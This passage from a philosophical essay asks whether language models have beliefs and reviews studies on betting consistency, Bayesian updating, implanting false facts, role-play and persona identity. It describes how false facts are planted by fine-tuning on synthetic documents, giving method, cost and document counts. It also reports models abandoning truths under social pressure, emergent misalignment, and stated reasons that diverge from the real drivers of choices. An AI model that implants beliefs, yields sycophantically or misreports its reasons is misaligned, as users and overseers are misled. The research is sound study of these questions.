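*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found a much worse match between what models state and what they do. The researchers asked seven models how likely the events in 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus were, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They then told the models the market's probability and had them bet with $100 of capital.

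If a model's probability p is higher than the market's probability m, it should bet on "yes". For a bettor who values money logarithmically, so that each extra dollar matters less the more she has, the best share of her capital to bet is

(p − m)/(1 − m)

With a p of 0.554 and an m of 0.454, this comes to 18.3%, or $18.30. But many of the models failed even to pick the right side. None bet in line with its stated probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models picked the wrong side more often than not.

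The stronger models failed even though they could do the calculation. When the researchers offered bets on a fair coin at unfair odds, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash all bet exactly the right amount. Small random changes in a model's estimate could explain some of the mistakes, since a model that puts an event at 52% in one conversation and 48% in the next will switch sides if the market price is 50%. But random changes wouldn't make it choose the wrong side most of the time.

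The new evidence from the market's probability doesn't explain much either. The model may reasonably have revised its estimate after seeing that probability. But if its estimate was 30% and the market is at 50%, moving halfway would bring the estimate to 40%, and "no" would still be the right bet.

Pal and colleagues' sample prompt for the Metaculus questions includes a worked example of a bet on "yes" but none of a bet on "no", which could have pushed models towards "yes". The models' bets under two different rules for valuing money also tended to be on the same side, with correlations of around 85% to 90%. So the bets had a fairly systematic cause other than the probabilities the models had stated.

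*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a different mistake, in which models often stated their uncertainty accurately but acted as if errors carried almost no penalty, even when the penalty was severe. For example, suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and staying silent scores 0. A model should then answer only if it is more than 90% confident. If it answers when it is 60% confident, it will lose 3 points on average.

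These findings show that a stated probability isn't always a good guide to what a model will do. But the strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's experiments did adjust their decisions to the stakes, so we can't generalize the findings to all language models. Pal and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and Smolin and Wilder's weaker models also had trouble with bets. Better models probably explain some of the difference in results, but the two studies also used different questions and prompts, so we can't tell how much.

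### Do degrees of belief have to obey the rules of probability?

Many philosophers and statisticians think that a rational agent should revise its degrees of belief by Bayes' theorem. For a patient and a new test result E, the theorem is

P(ill | E) = P(E | ill)P(ill) / [P(E | ill)P(ill) + P(E | healthy)P(healthy)]

Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 0.3 probability of diabetes. It also estimates that a certain test result has a probability of 0.6 if the patient has diabetes and 0.2 if not. After seeing that result, it should raise its probability of diabetes to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.14), or about 0.56. If it states 0.9 instead, its estimates are inconsistent.

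Pal and colleagues ran this test with real patient records. They compared the probability each model gave after seeing the extra evidence with the probability that Bayes' theorem implied from the model's other estimates. The average squared difference was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, equivalent to a gap of about 24 percentage points every time. It was higher for the other six models, up to about 0.25. Every model except GPT-4o gave less accurate estimates after seeing the extra evidence than before.

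The models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't reason first. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) likewise found that models without reasoning failed to update accurately, regardless of developer or release date. Size seems to help, since *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models updated more consistently. But in strategic games, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that updating became less Bayesian as the interaction went on.

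*From Prompts to Posteriors* also reports that models' estimates often broke basic rules of probability when researchers collected the estimates in separate conversations. One such rule is that the probabilities of all the possible answers to a question should add up to 1. Stronger models mostly followed these rules within a single conversation. But a model can use its earlier answers in that conversation to make the next one fit, so this consistency is weaker evidence of a stable underlying belief than consistency across separate conversations would be.

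A model can do better on a task by departing from Bayes' theorem. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to take in evidence, measuring departures from the theorem with an "information processing gap", which is zero for a perfect Bayesian update. Some methods produced nearly perfect updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often led to better results on the task. The researchers conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is partly wrong. If a model greatly overestimates how strongly a symptom indicates a disease, applying Bayes' theorem exactly will make it overconfident, and a more cautious rule may bring it closer to the truth.

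Yamin and colleagues also checked whether models' estimates are consistent with each other. An overall probability must equal the average of the probabilities for each group, weighted by group size. If a model estimates that 30% of certain patients are obese, and that diabetes affects 40% of the obese patients and 10% of the rest, its overall probability of diabetes should be 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19. All the models made substantial errors. Models that did well on the tests comparing stated probabilities with decisions didn't necessarily do well on this one.

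So a set of probabilities can fit a model's decisions without obeying the rules of probability. A doctor might base every decision about a patient on her estimate that diabetes is 30% likely, even if her other estimates imply 19%. We would say that she believes it is 30% likely and has made a mistake, not that she has no belief. People break the rules of probability too, so a dispositionalist who demanded perfect coherence would have to deny that people have degrees of belief.

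### The reasons models give

A model can also state why it made a choice, and we can test that reason against its other choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs. Each drug had a low, medium or high rating for efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients would keep taking it. Neither drug was better on every factor, so the model had to make a trade-off. It also had to name the factor that mattered most.

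From several thousand of these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to each factor:

logit P(choose A) = β₀ + Σ β_f × d_f

Here d_f is how many levels better A is than B on factor f, and β_f is that factor's weight. Suppose that β₀ is 0, efficacy has a weight of 1.5, and safety has a weight of 1. If A is one level better than B on efficacy, one level worse on safety, and otherwise equal, the sum is 0.5, and the model should choose A about 62% of the time. Efficacy would be the main factor behind that choice.

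The estimated weights correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices about drugs, policies and software. But the model named the factor with the largest weight in only 61.0% of cases. Some of the mismatches are minor, because two factors sometimes mattered almost equally. The mismatch rate was 42% when the two largest weights were close together and 11% when they were far apart.

To check the remaining disagreements, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the model had named one factor and the weights pointed to another, removed one factor from the description, and asked again. Removing the factor the weights pointed to changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36%. The weights were therefore a better guide to what the choice depended on than the model's explanation.

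The model's choices were largely predictable, so these results are compatible with it having stable priorities, but they are a reason not to rely on its statements about those priorities. Ryle's skater similarly insisted that the ice would hold but called his children away from the middle.

### What a sceptic can accept

Someone can accept all of these results and still deny that language models believe anything. A representationalist can point out that researchers calculated z from a model's answers and haven't shown that the network contains anything corresponding to it. Schwitzgebel's wide dispositionalism also requires a believer to be disposed to have experiences, and none of these experiments tests for that. The results help interpretationists most, because the results concern prediction.

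Even an interpretationist has to account for much simpler systems. A spreadsheet could calculate a patient's risk of kidney disease from a few measurements, display it, and recommend screening if the risk is above a threshold the user has entered. One hidden number would predict its outputs perfectly, and the spreadsheet would never show a framing effect, but few people would say it believes the patient is ill.

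Wilder accepts on his blog that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. He argues that a system has beliefs only if its behaviour can be predicted by comparison with what a rational agent ought to believe and do in the circumstances. But the spreadsheet also meets this standard if its formula is good.

The spreadsheet can't explain what kidneys do, question a measurement that looks like a typing error, or use the same information to judge who is lying in a game of Werewolf. A language model can do many such things, so a consistent degree of belief about the patient is one part of a much larger pattern. That pattern is a better reason to attribute the belief to the model than the accuracy of its predictions alone. But the experiments measure only a small part of it, so they can't settle by themselves whether the model has the belief.

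Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions, with prompts that specified what the model should consider. All sixteen questions about a patient's kidneys, for instance, mention chronic kidney disease. A doctor who thought a patient probably had the disease would also hesitate to prescribe a painkiller that strains the kidneys, even if nobody had asked about kidneys.

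## Do the attributed beliefs reach indirect tasks and survive challenge?

Some attributed beliefs reach indirect tasks and survive challenge. In 2025, researchers trained false facts into a language model. The model then used the more plausible ones in tasks that didn't mention them, and defended them in argument. Other researchers found that many models would abandon obvious truths, such as that the Earth is round, if a user pressed them in the right way.

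Suppose that whenever someone asks how hot the oven should be for a cake, a model answers "450°F" (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C). This is a single disposition, and a recorded message could give the same answer. A baker who believed it would also set her oven to 450°F, expect the oven's parts to wear out sooner, and think that a cookbook recommending 350°F was wrong. She wouldn't drop the belief just because a friend seemed annoyed. On a dispositional view, this breadth and stability are much of what makes the pattern a belief, so direct questions leave most of it untested.

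False facts are useful for testing whether a belief reaches indirect tasks. A model that knows Paris is the capital of France and also knows where the French parliament meets may have read the two facts separately. But its original training text contains little about what would follow if bakers used 450°F, so if that figure affects how the model estimates a bakery's costs, the model has probably made the connection itself.

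### Three ways to implant a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in the model Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the facts into four classes by how hard they thought each would be to implant.

| Class | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025. | Nothing the model has read |
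| Events before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. | Reports in its training data |
| Subtle falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. | Technical knowledge, if one thinks about it |
| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law. | Basic science or history |

For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with background and consequences. They then tried three methods:

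- Prompting. Another model wrote 20 system prompts arguing for the fact, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
- Direct editing. An algorithm called AlphaEdit altered particular weights to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F.
- Training on synthetic documents. A model generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on these and on 40,000 ordinary web texts.

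The documents for one fact came to about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate. Implanting a fact typically began to work after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and more documents helped with egregious facts. Facts to which the model already assigned a fairly high probability were easier to implant. This prior probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.

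### Tasks that never mention the fact

To test breadth, the researchers gave the model practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They asked about direct consequences, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment. They also asked for rough calculations, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

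Prompting and training on documents both worked well, but much less well for egregious facts in the practical tasks. Some effects were quite indirect. For example, a false law of gravity changed the model's estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Direct editing worked badly and often implanted only one consequence of a fact.

Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on 40,000 documents that were all paraphrases of the original description. It answered direct questions about as well as a model trained on the same number of varied documents, but did much worse on the indirect tasks. So a model can learn to state a fact without learning to use it, which is the difference that matters to a dispositionalist.

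The trained models sometimes used a fact where it wasn't relevant. A model trained on a false story about a drug for a nerve disease might mention the drug in an answer about careers in health policy. People who believe something don't usually mention it at every opportunity. The researchers reduced this problem by mixing the web texts into the training data and starting each synthetic document with a special tag that the model wasn't trained to produce.

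The results probably make the beliefs look somewhat broader than they were. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out responses that did not clearly fit either. The synthetic documents may also have stated some of the consequences being tested. For events after the training data ended, the original model often already favoured the false version, because the true events had been surprising.

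### Defending the fact

To test stability, the researchers told the model that it had recently been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

Models given the claim in a prompt often abandoned it when challenged. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, unless it was egregiously false, and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. More reasoning time made little difference. In one run, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B noted that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F.

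These models don't seem to have been pretending. When the researchers told an untrained model to pretend that a false fact was true, it did well on direct questions but much worse when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning.

Stability alone is not a sign of belief, however. A model that repeated "450°F" whatever it was told would pass all of these tests. According to Schwitzgebel's fifth condition for belief*, a model should keep a belief unless it gets evidence against it, and its opponent in the debate was arguing for the truth. People also resist good arguments, so this doesn't show that the models had no beliefs. But the models also acquired the beliefs in an unusual way. They accepted a fact just as readily whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Most people would trust a well-known cookery school more than an anonymous web page.

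### A law of gravity that the model uses and rejects

Newton's law says that the gravitational pull between two bodies is proportional to 1/r², where r is the distance between them. Under the implanted law it is proportional to 1/r³. If the pull is 800 newtons at a certain distance, then at twice that distance it is

800/2² = 200 newtons under Newton's law, and 800/2³ = 100 newtons under the implanted law.

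After training on the documents, the model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false.

The request to find an error implies that there is one, which may have made the model more likely to report one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same request usually failed to expose the more plausible false facts. The model must also have retained enough ordinary physics to identify the mistake when asked to look for one.

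Schwitzgebel would probably say that the model is in between believing and not believing the inverse-cube law, like Geraldine with her son's smoking. A representationalist could say that the network stores both laws and that the question determines which one it retrieves. Similarly, a student who has practised with a wrong formula may use it throughout an exam and still notice the mistake when she sees the formula in a book. For predicting the model's behaviour, it is more useful to know that it uses one law to calculate and the other to criticise than to decide whether it believes the inverse-cube law.

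### Do the activations look like ordinary knowledge?

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the implanted facts. In models trained on documents, the probes mostly classified the false fact as true and the true one as false, except for the most egregious facts. The same happened in prompted models, although those models often gave up the false facts in argument. So a standard truth probe doesn't show how firmly a model holds a claim.

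In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model and looked for any direction in its activations that could separate true from false, including on facts not used to train the probe. They found one that identified most of the implanted falsehoods. But this kind of probe could not distinguish real knowledge from any of the false events dated after the training data ended, or from three of the five dated before then.

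The probe may have detected traces of the synthetic documents' wording rather than disbelief. These documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do.

### How far other kinds of training spread

In June 2026, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* applied similar tests to models playing historical figures. The researchers had the model assert a claim its character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. They then told it that many experts disagreed, or asked a separate question whose answer depended on the claim.

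They first fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 sample answers for each character. The model took on the character's identity in 98% of its answers, but stood by his false beliefs only 14% of the time and reasoned from them 35% of the time. A more thorough method, which also trained the model on a written account of the character's outlook and on his reflections about himself, raised the last two figures to 62% and 70%. Sounding like Darwin is therefore a much narrower disposition than reasoning as he would have.

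Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts, and their method may work less well for opinions. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training a model on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnosis changed the sentiment of its answers to closely related questions, but not its answers to loosely related ones or its behaviour in practical tasks. Training on liberal or conservative conversations did affect a practical task that measured gender bias, even though the model's answers shifted less as questions moved further from the training topics.

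In the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, a few core beliefs about oneself produce many everyday reactions. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports an experiment based on this theory, which trained ten models only on brief reactions that would come from one such belief, such as the belief that one is incapable. Their answers to the untrained parts of a clinical questionnaire moved towards the belief by 14 to 24 percentage points. Models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable also answered "I don't know" to factual questions they had previously been able to answer, about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. Those questions didn't concern the model's opinion of itself, so this is good evidence that the attributed belief has broad effects.

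### Can a user talk a model out of a basic truth?

Slocum and colleagues' models held on to falsehoods despite good arguments against them. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether bad arguments would make models give up truths. They define a core belief as one that a person treats as fixed while interpreting everything else. Wittgenstein gave the example "I have hands", which people don't normally base on evidence or treat as open to doubt.

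The researchers tried to make models accept five false statements:

- The Earth is flat.
- The Apollo Moon landing was fake.
- Barcelona is the capital of Spain.
- Evolution is false.
- 2 + 2 = 5.

The messages put four kinds of pressure on the model. Some appealed to friendship and trust, some argued that a system trained on text can't really know anything, some used the model's small concessions to demand larger ones, and some criticised its style of arguing instead of answering its arguments. None offered evidence about Spain or the Moon.

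All eight models from October 2025 eventually gave in, typically within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship and trust were enough. In February 2026 the researchers tested eight successors, some of which were much harder to move. The accounts of what happened next differ:

- The main text of the March 2026 version says that every model that had resisted the earlier pressure gave in once the researchers criticised how it was arguing. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* concluded at that point that all current models fall short of human-level cognition.
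- The supplement from the same month says that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted in all five subjects. GPT-5.2 didn't give in once in 65 turns, while the smaller GPT-5 mini gave in on all five.
- The October 2026 version claims only that the tested commitments were not invariably maintained. It no longer says that the order of the different kinds of pressure makes no difference.

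The first two accounts are compatible if the supplement describes only a standard set of messages and the researchers needed further arguments to persuade the three strongest models. But the supplement shows Gemini 3 Pro accepting that evolution is false after an appeal to trust, whereas the March text lists that model among those that resisted such appeals entirely. The evidence supports only the modest October claim.

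It is a weak claim, because one surrender in five runs was enough for a model to fail on a statement. If a model gave in 10% of the time and the runs were independent, the probability of at least one surrender would be

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

for a single statement, and 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93 for at least one of the five statements. Sokol and colleagues defend the criterion on the grounds that a user has one conversation, not an average of many. This is a good reason to worry about the failures, but it doesn't tell us how common they are.

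### No belief, weak belief or politeness?

A model that gives in may never have believed the truth, may have believed it weakly, or may still believe it and be humouring the user.

The first explanation is the least plausible, because before the pressure began the models firmly rejected the false statements and could give evidence against them. Sokol and colleagues count a model as believing something if it consistently asserts it, justifies it and draws the right conclusions from it. They were asking whether any of these beliefs are unshakeable, and a belief can be real without being unshakeable.

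Weak belief is harder to rule out. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* suggests the useful standard that a model shouldn't defer more often when it is more confident, however deferential it is overall. If a model gave in far less often on answers it was sure of, its resistance would be some evidence of how strong its beliefs are, but politeness would be a better explanation if it gave in equally often on everything. In the March version, the models gave up the statement about Spain's capital most easily and 2 + 2 = 4 least easily. That looks like a difference in strength of belief, but the researchers tested only one statement per subject and adapted the conversations as they went, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the subject.

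The older models probably gave in largely out of something like politeness, since a user's friendship isn't evidence about geography. Some models also corrected themselves later. Gemini 3 Pro accepted that evolution was false, but a few messages later it refused to repeat the claim and explained that it had been trying to fit in with the user's framework.

We could learn more by giving a model an indirect task right after it gives in to a challenge. For example, once it has agreed that the Earth is flat, we could ask it for a route from Sydney to Santiago and see whether the route still crosses the Pacific. One model, after agreeing, described a flat Earth in detail, with the sun circling overhead. The March version compared this to the way human beliefs spread, but the October version acknowledges that the model might only have been reasoning from a supposition.

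The researchers also counted a model as giving in if it suspended judgement. Sokol and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a friendly personality and argued with it at length about the Moon landing. It finally said that it had no justified estimate of whether the landing had happened, and that if it had to give a number, it would say 50% to show that it was withholding judgement. Many philosophy students have conceded to a sceptic that they can't prove the external world exists, but they still act as if it does, so the concession changed little. Nobody checked whether GPT-5.2's concession changed how it behaved afterwards.

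Sokol and colleagues take the friendly personality's effect as a sign that the model's usual firmness is only a constraint added in training. The source of the firmness doesn't matter much to a dispositionalist, since schoolchildren also learn their multiplication tables by being corrected. A bigger concern is that a change of tone could remove the firmness, because that would make the disposition narrower than it had seemed. But the result comes from one model and one topic, and the personality may have masked the belief instead of removing it.

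Sokol and colleagues also say that people protect their core beliefs, if necessary by making up excuses, but they didn't test any people with the same conversations. Other experiments suggest that people yield too. In Solomon Asch's studies of the 1950s, about three-quarters of participants agreed at least once with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. Some said afterwards that they had known the answer was wrong. Most participants would have failed if yielding once counted as failure. A judgment about a line's length isn't a core belief, though, and it would presumably be much harder to get an adult to say sincerely that 2 + 2 = 5.

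### Views that drift in long conversations

A model's expressed views can also change without a deliberate challenge. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave the model Gemma 3 27B ready-made conversations as though it had taken part in them. In one, the model gradually claimed to be conscious. Its accuracy on general factual questions then fell only from 99% to 95%. The researchers also asked about its own consciousness, counting denials as correct, and accuracy on those questions fell from 86% to 36%. After a conversation about the spiritual power of chakras, its accuracy on that subject fell from 78% to zero.

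The activations also changed. A direction that had separated true answers from false ones reversed for questions about the conversation's topic, but mostly held for general facts. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth with each speaker. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think the model was adapting to a role rather than changing its underlying knowledge.

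Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, had two instances of the same model talk freely for 60 messages, starting from "Hello!", and repeated this with six models. They then gave each model two surveys designed for people, with the conversation still in its context. One survey measures how far respondents see the world as good, safe, interesting and alive. The models' scores rose on all four scales, moving closer to the human average. On the other survey, their answers shifted towards the views that truth and morality are relative and that nature is conscious, and away from mechanistic explanations of the world. The conversations changed more answers than the opening instructions did on their own.

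Lopez-Sola and colleagues use "belief" in roughly the interpretationist sense, and they allow that the models may have only quasi-beliefs. By that standard, survey answers are a small part of the evidence. Someone who came to believe the world was safer might also lend money more readily or worry less about a late train. After the conversations, most of the models that had room to improve refused harmful requests more often, which is a change in behaviour, but one model also did so after a conversation about arithmetic. The change may therefore have little to do with any new view of the world.

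It is also less surprising for a model to change its mind about whether nature is conscious than about the capital of Spain. Thoughtful people disagree about the first, and an evening's conversation can change their minds. But a person who has been persuaded usually remembers it the next day, whereas a model's new views normally end with the conversation.

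## Is it the model, the conversation or the character that believes?

A disposition has to belong to something, as fragility belongs to a glass. With a language model, it is harder to say what has the disposition, because one network produces many conversations at once, and the characters in them can contradict one another. The trained model is a reasonable candidate for the holder of beliefs that affect its output almost everywhere, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France. The conversation is a better candidate when the belief comes from something a user has just said. Characters are the hardest case, because a new one can take over halfway through a conversation.

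### A belief that only one conversation has

Suppose the woman by the frozen pond tells a chatbot that she has measured the ice and found it two centimetres thick. She asks for a plan for her son's birthday party at the pond, and the plan keeps the children on the bank. If she asked whether he could skate there, the chatbot would say no, even if she insisted without giving a reason that he would be fine. If she reported a week of hard frost, it would advise her to measure again. This is most of the pattern that Schwitzgebel requires for belief*. So on the narrow view, "It believes that the ice on her pond is thin" is true if "it" refers to this conversation.

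Her neighbour then opens a new conversation with the same model and asks about the same pond, and the chatbot asks him how thick the ice is. The sentence is therefore false of the model, which has the dispositions only when its context contains the woman's measurement. If the neighbour replies that he has measured twenty centimetres, his conversation will acquire the dispositions that go with believing the ice is thick. A model that believed whatever any of its conversations believed would then believe both that the ice is thin and that it is thick.

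In both conversations, the model would treat two centimetres of ice as too thin to hold a child. Neither user said it was, and the model would do the same in almost any other conversation about ice, so it makes sense to attribute this belief to the model.

### Models, machines and threads

Philosophers have proposed at least six candidates for what has a language model's beliefs.

| Candidate | What it is | When it ends |
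|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network, wherever it runs | When nobody has a copy of the weights |
| Hardware instance | One machine running the model | When the machine stops running it |
| Virtual instance | One model's part in one conversation, on whatever machines | When the conversation ends or another model takes over |
| Thread | The chain of steps that makes up a conversation | When the conversation ends |
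| Instance-persona | The part of a virtual instance that has one persona | When the persona changes or the virtual instance ends |
| Model-persona | Whatever in a model produces one persona, in all its conversations | When the model can no longer produce that persona |

Chalmers favours the thread. Beckmann and Butlin explain in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) that he rejects the model partly because it behaves so differently in different contexts, and partly because it doesn't change during a conversation. Hardware is no better a candidate, because a company may process successive messages in New York, Texas and California, on machines that each handle many other conversations at the same time. If the machine were the believer, the woman would be talking to several believers in turn, each of which would also be talking to other people.

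Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's definition of a thread as a series of instances in which each is the successor of the one before. Strictly, the series is made up of the periods the instances spend on each step. An instance is the successor of another if it receives the conversation's history as its context, which is roughly like having the earlier instance's memories. The third reply the woman receives may come from a different machine, or even a different model, but whatever produces it has received her measurement.

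Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman also individuate agents by conversation, but for a different reason. They start from interpretationism, so they look for the thing whose behaviour we can predict best by attributing to it a fairly simple, consistent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing things more finely than necessary. A whole model fails this test, but an instance in a single conversation usually passes. We can predict much of what it will do by supposing that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to achieve any goals set in its prompt.

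Jonathan Birch objects that only a written record connects one step of a conversation to the next, so the lasting partner that users seem to meet is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than text connects the steps. As a network processes each token, it stores activations that it can use for every later token. When Llama 3 70B has read 100 tokens and is processing the next one, it has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to these stored activations.

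Some of the material resembles a plan. Asked to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and a pattern for "rabbit" was active before it began the line. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would receive the words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that changing the model probably produces a different mind, so they prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

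This is a good argument about plans but a weaker one about beliefs. A new model that reads the woman's measurement will also keep the children off the ice, so a dispositionalist would say that the belief has survived, even though the activations underlying it are entirely new, and that it would be gone if the new model ignored the measurement.

Congdon doubts that even a conversation thread is a single unit. He expects that two models alternating tokens would still write coherent replies, and concludes that any real unit is about as small as one token. But if the two models together reliably warned people off thin ice, a dispositionalist would have reason to attribute the belief to the conversation as a whole.

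### Five lines of reasoning about one patient

Two conversations can also come apart when both users say exactly the same thing, because a model samples its reasoning. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder measured how much this matters. They tested two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, on 30 cases each of kidney disease, Werewolf and social science:

1. They asked the model how likely it was that, for example, a patient had kidney disease, and told it to write out its reasoning. They didn't ask for a number. They repeated this five times for each case, which produced five different stretches of reasoning.
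2. After each stretch, they asked for a probability five times in separate runs.

This gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 probabilities for each model and subject. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in answers about the same case depended on which stretch of reasoning came first:

share = V₁/(V₁ + V₂)

V₁ is the variance between the five branches, and V₂ is the variance among answers on the same branch. Suppose a branch's average typically differs from the average for the patient by 10 percentage points, and a single answer typically differs from its branch's average also by 10. The share is then 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5, which is about what Smolin and Wilder usually found.

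In a second experiment, they sampled 20 stretches of reasoning, or branches, per case and asked all sixteen of their questions after each one. As in their main experiment, they predicted the decisions from the answers about probability, and vice versa. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when the evidence came from the same branch. But evidence from another branch of the same case usually still gave better predictions than chance.

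Attributing a degree of belief to both the model and an instance can be useful. The model may tend to judge a patient to be at high risk, while one instance has reasoned its way to 60% confidence and another to 40%. To predict what an instance will recommend, we should ask that instance if we can, although asking another also gives some evidence.

The agreement between branches doesn't show that they all draw on one belief in the weights. Every branch starts from the same description, and any competent reader would rate an elderly patient with diabetes as more at risk than a healthy young one. Comparing branches from different models would show how much the shared weights add to the agreement. Both models are also much weaker than the best ones of 2026, whose branches may give more similar answers.

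The result also doesn't mean that each branch is a separate believer. About half of the variation remained after the reasoning was fixed, so even instances that shared the same reasoning hadn't settled on a number. If every difference in dispositions made a new believer, each new sentence would create one. The same doctor may reach different estimates when she thinks about a case on Monday and again on Tuesday.

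### Is the character's belief the model's?

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a simulator that plays characters. Suppose a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup outputs that France are the champions. On their account, the model is playing a helpful, well-informed person of 2018, and that character has the belief. The model doesn't literally believe it, and the simulator has no beliefs of its own, "not even simulated versions".

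Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, fails to guess it and gives up. The chatbot then names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. A person who had chosen an object would name the same one each time. They think the chatbot's character is also undecided, with a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on. They note that a model could avoid this problem in the game by recording its choice in hidden notes, which many current models could do in their reasoning.

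The game is good evidence that the chatbot had no particular object in mind. But if we ask for the capital of France in the same test, a model will name Paris however often we repeat the question. Shanahan and colleagues themselves suggest repeating questions to tell invented answers, which vary, from honest mistakes, which don't. The consistent answer about Paris therefore shows the kind of stable disposition that a dispositionalist looks for, and Shanahan and colleagues need a further reason to deny that it amounts to belief.

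Calling a chatbot's behaviour role-play doesn't identify what holds the beliefs. We can tell an actor's beliefs from those of the medieval monk he plays because he drops the part when he goes home, and a model told to play a monk will usually drop the part when asked. But Shanahan and colleagues hold that chatbots are role-playing "all the way down", so the ordinary assistant is also a role, with no equivalent of the actor behind it. They also limited their argument to base models, which developers haven't yet fine-tuned to act as assistants, and said the effect of fine-tuning was unclear.

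Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, draw the opposite conclusion from a similar picture. If Roberta plays a ruthless queen in Dungeons and Dragons, we can predict what the queen will do from Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her ideas about the part, so we don't need to count the queen as a second mind. Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character has no such player behind it, because outside the format of a conversation the network's output often doesn't look like the behaviour of anyone with beliefs. They therefore attribute the beliefs to the character, which they think emerges from the exchange between the user and the network and can survive a change of model. They make an exception for thin characters. If a user writes only "You are a pirate", that instruction alone may be enough to explain the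 pirate talk.

Probe results partly support a distinction between playing a part and a deeper change in the model. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* put probe readings on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. A system prompt made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the historical character in every test answer, but barely changed how the model represented truth. Fine-tuning on sample answers raised the readings for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05.

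The researchers compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In a misaligned version of the same model, readings for false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The misaligned version defended the false statements in a wider test set 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time. But even with this deeper change, it gave misaligned answers to only 6% of general questions.

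### Personas as believers

Beckmann and Butlin take such changes as a reason to consider personas. They use "persona" to mean a stable set of dispositions that we can recognise again and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. The helpful assistant is one example, and "Aura" may be another. Aura is Chalmers's name for the seemingly conscious being that many users say emerged from their long conversations with a chatbot.

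They rely partly on a study that had models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded the models' average activations in each role. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, compared with 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The main direction ran from roles like the usual assistant to fantastical ones.

Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had taken on the persona Aura, then altered the activations it had stored for its own earlier replies, without changing the text. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original activations and a "language model" with the altered ones. The stored activations therefore help maintain a persona from one reply to the next.

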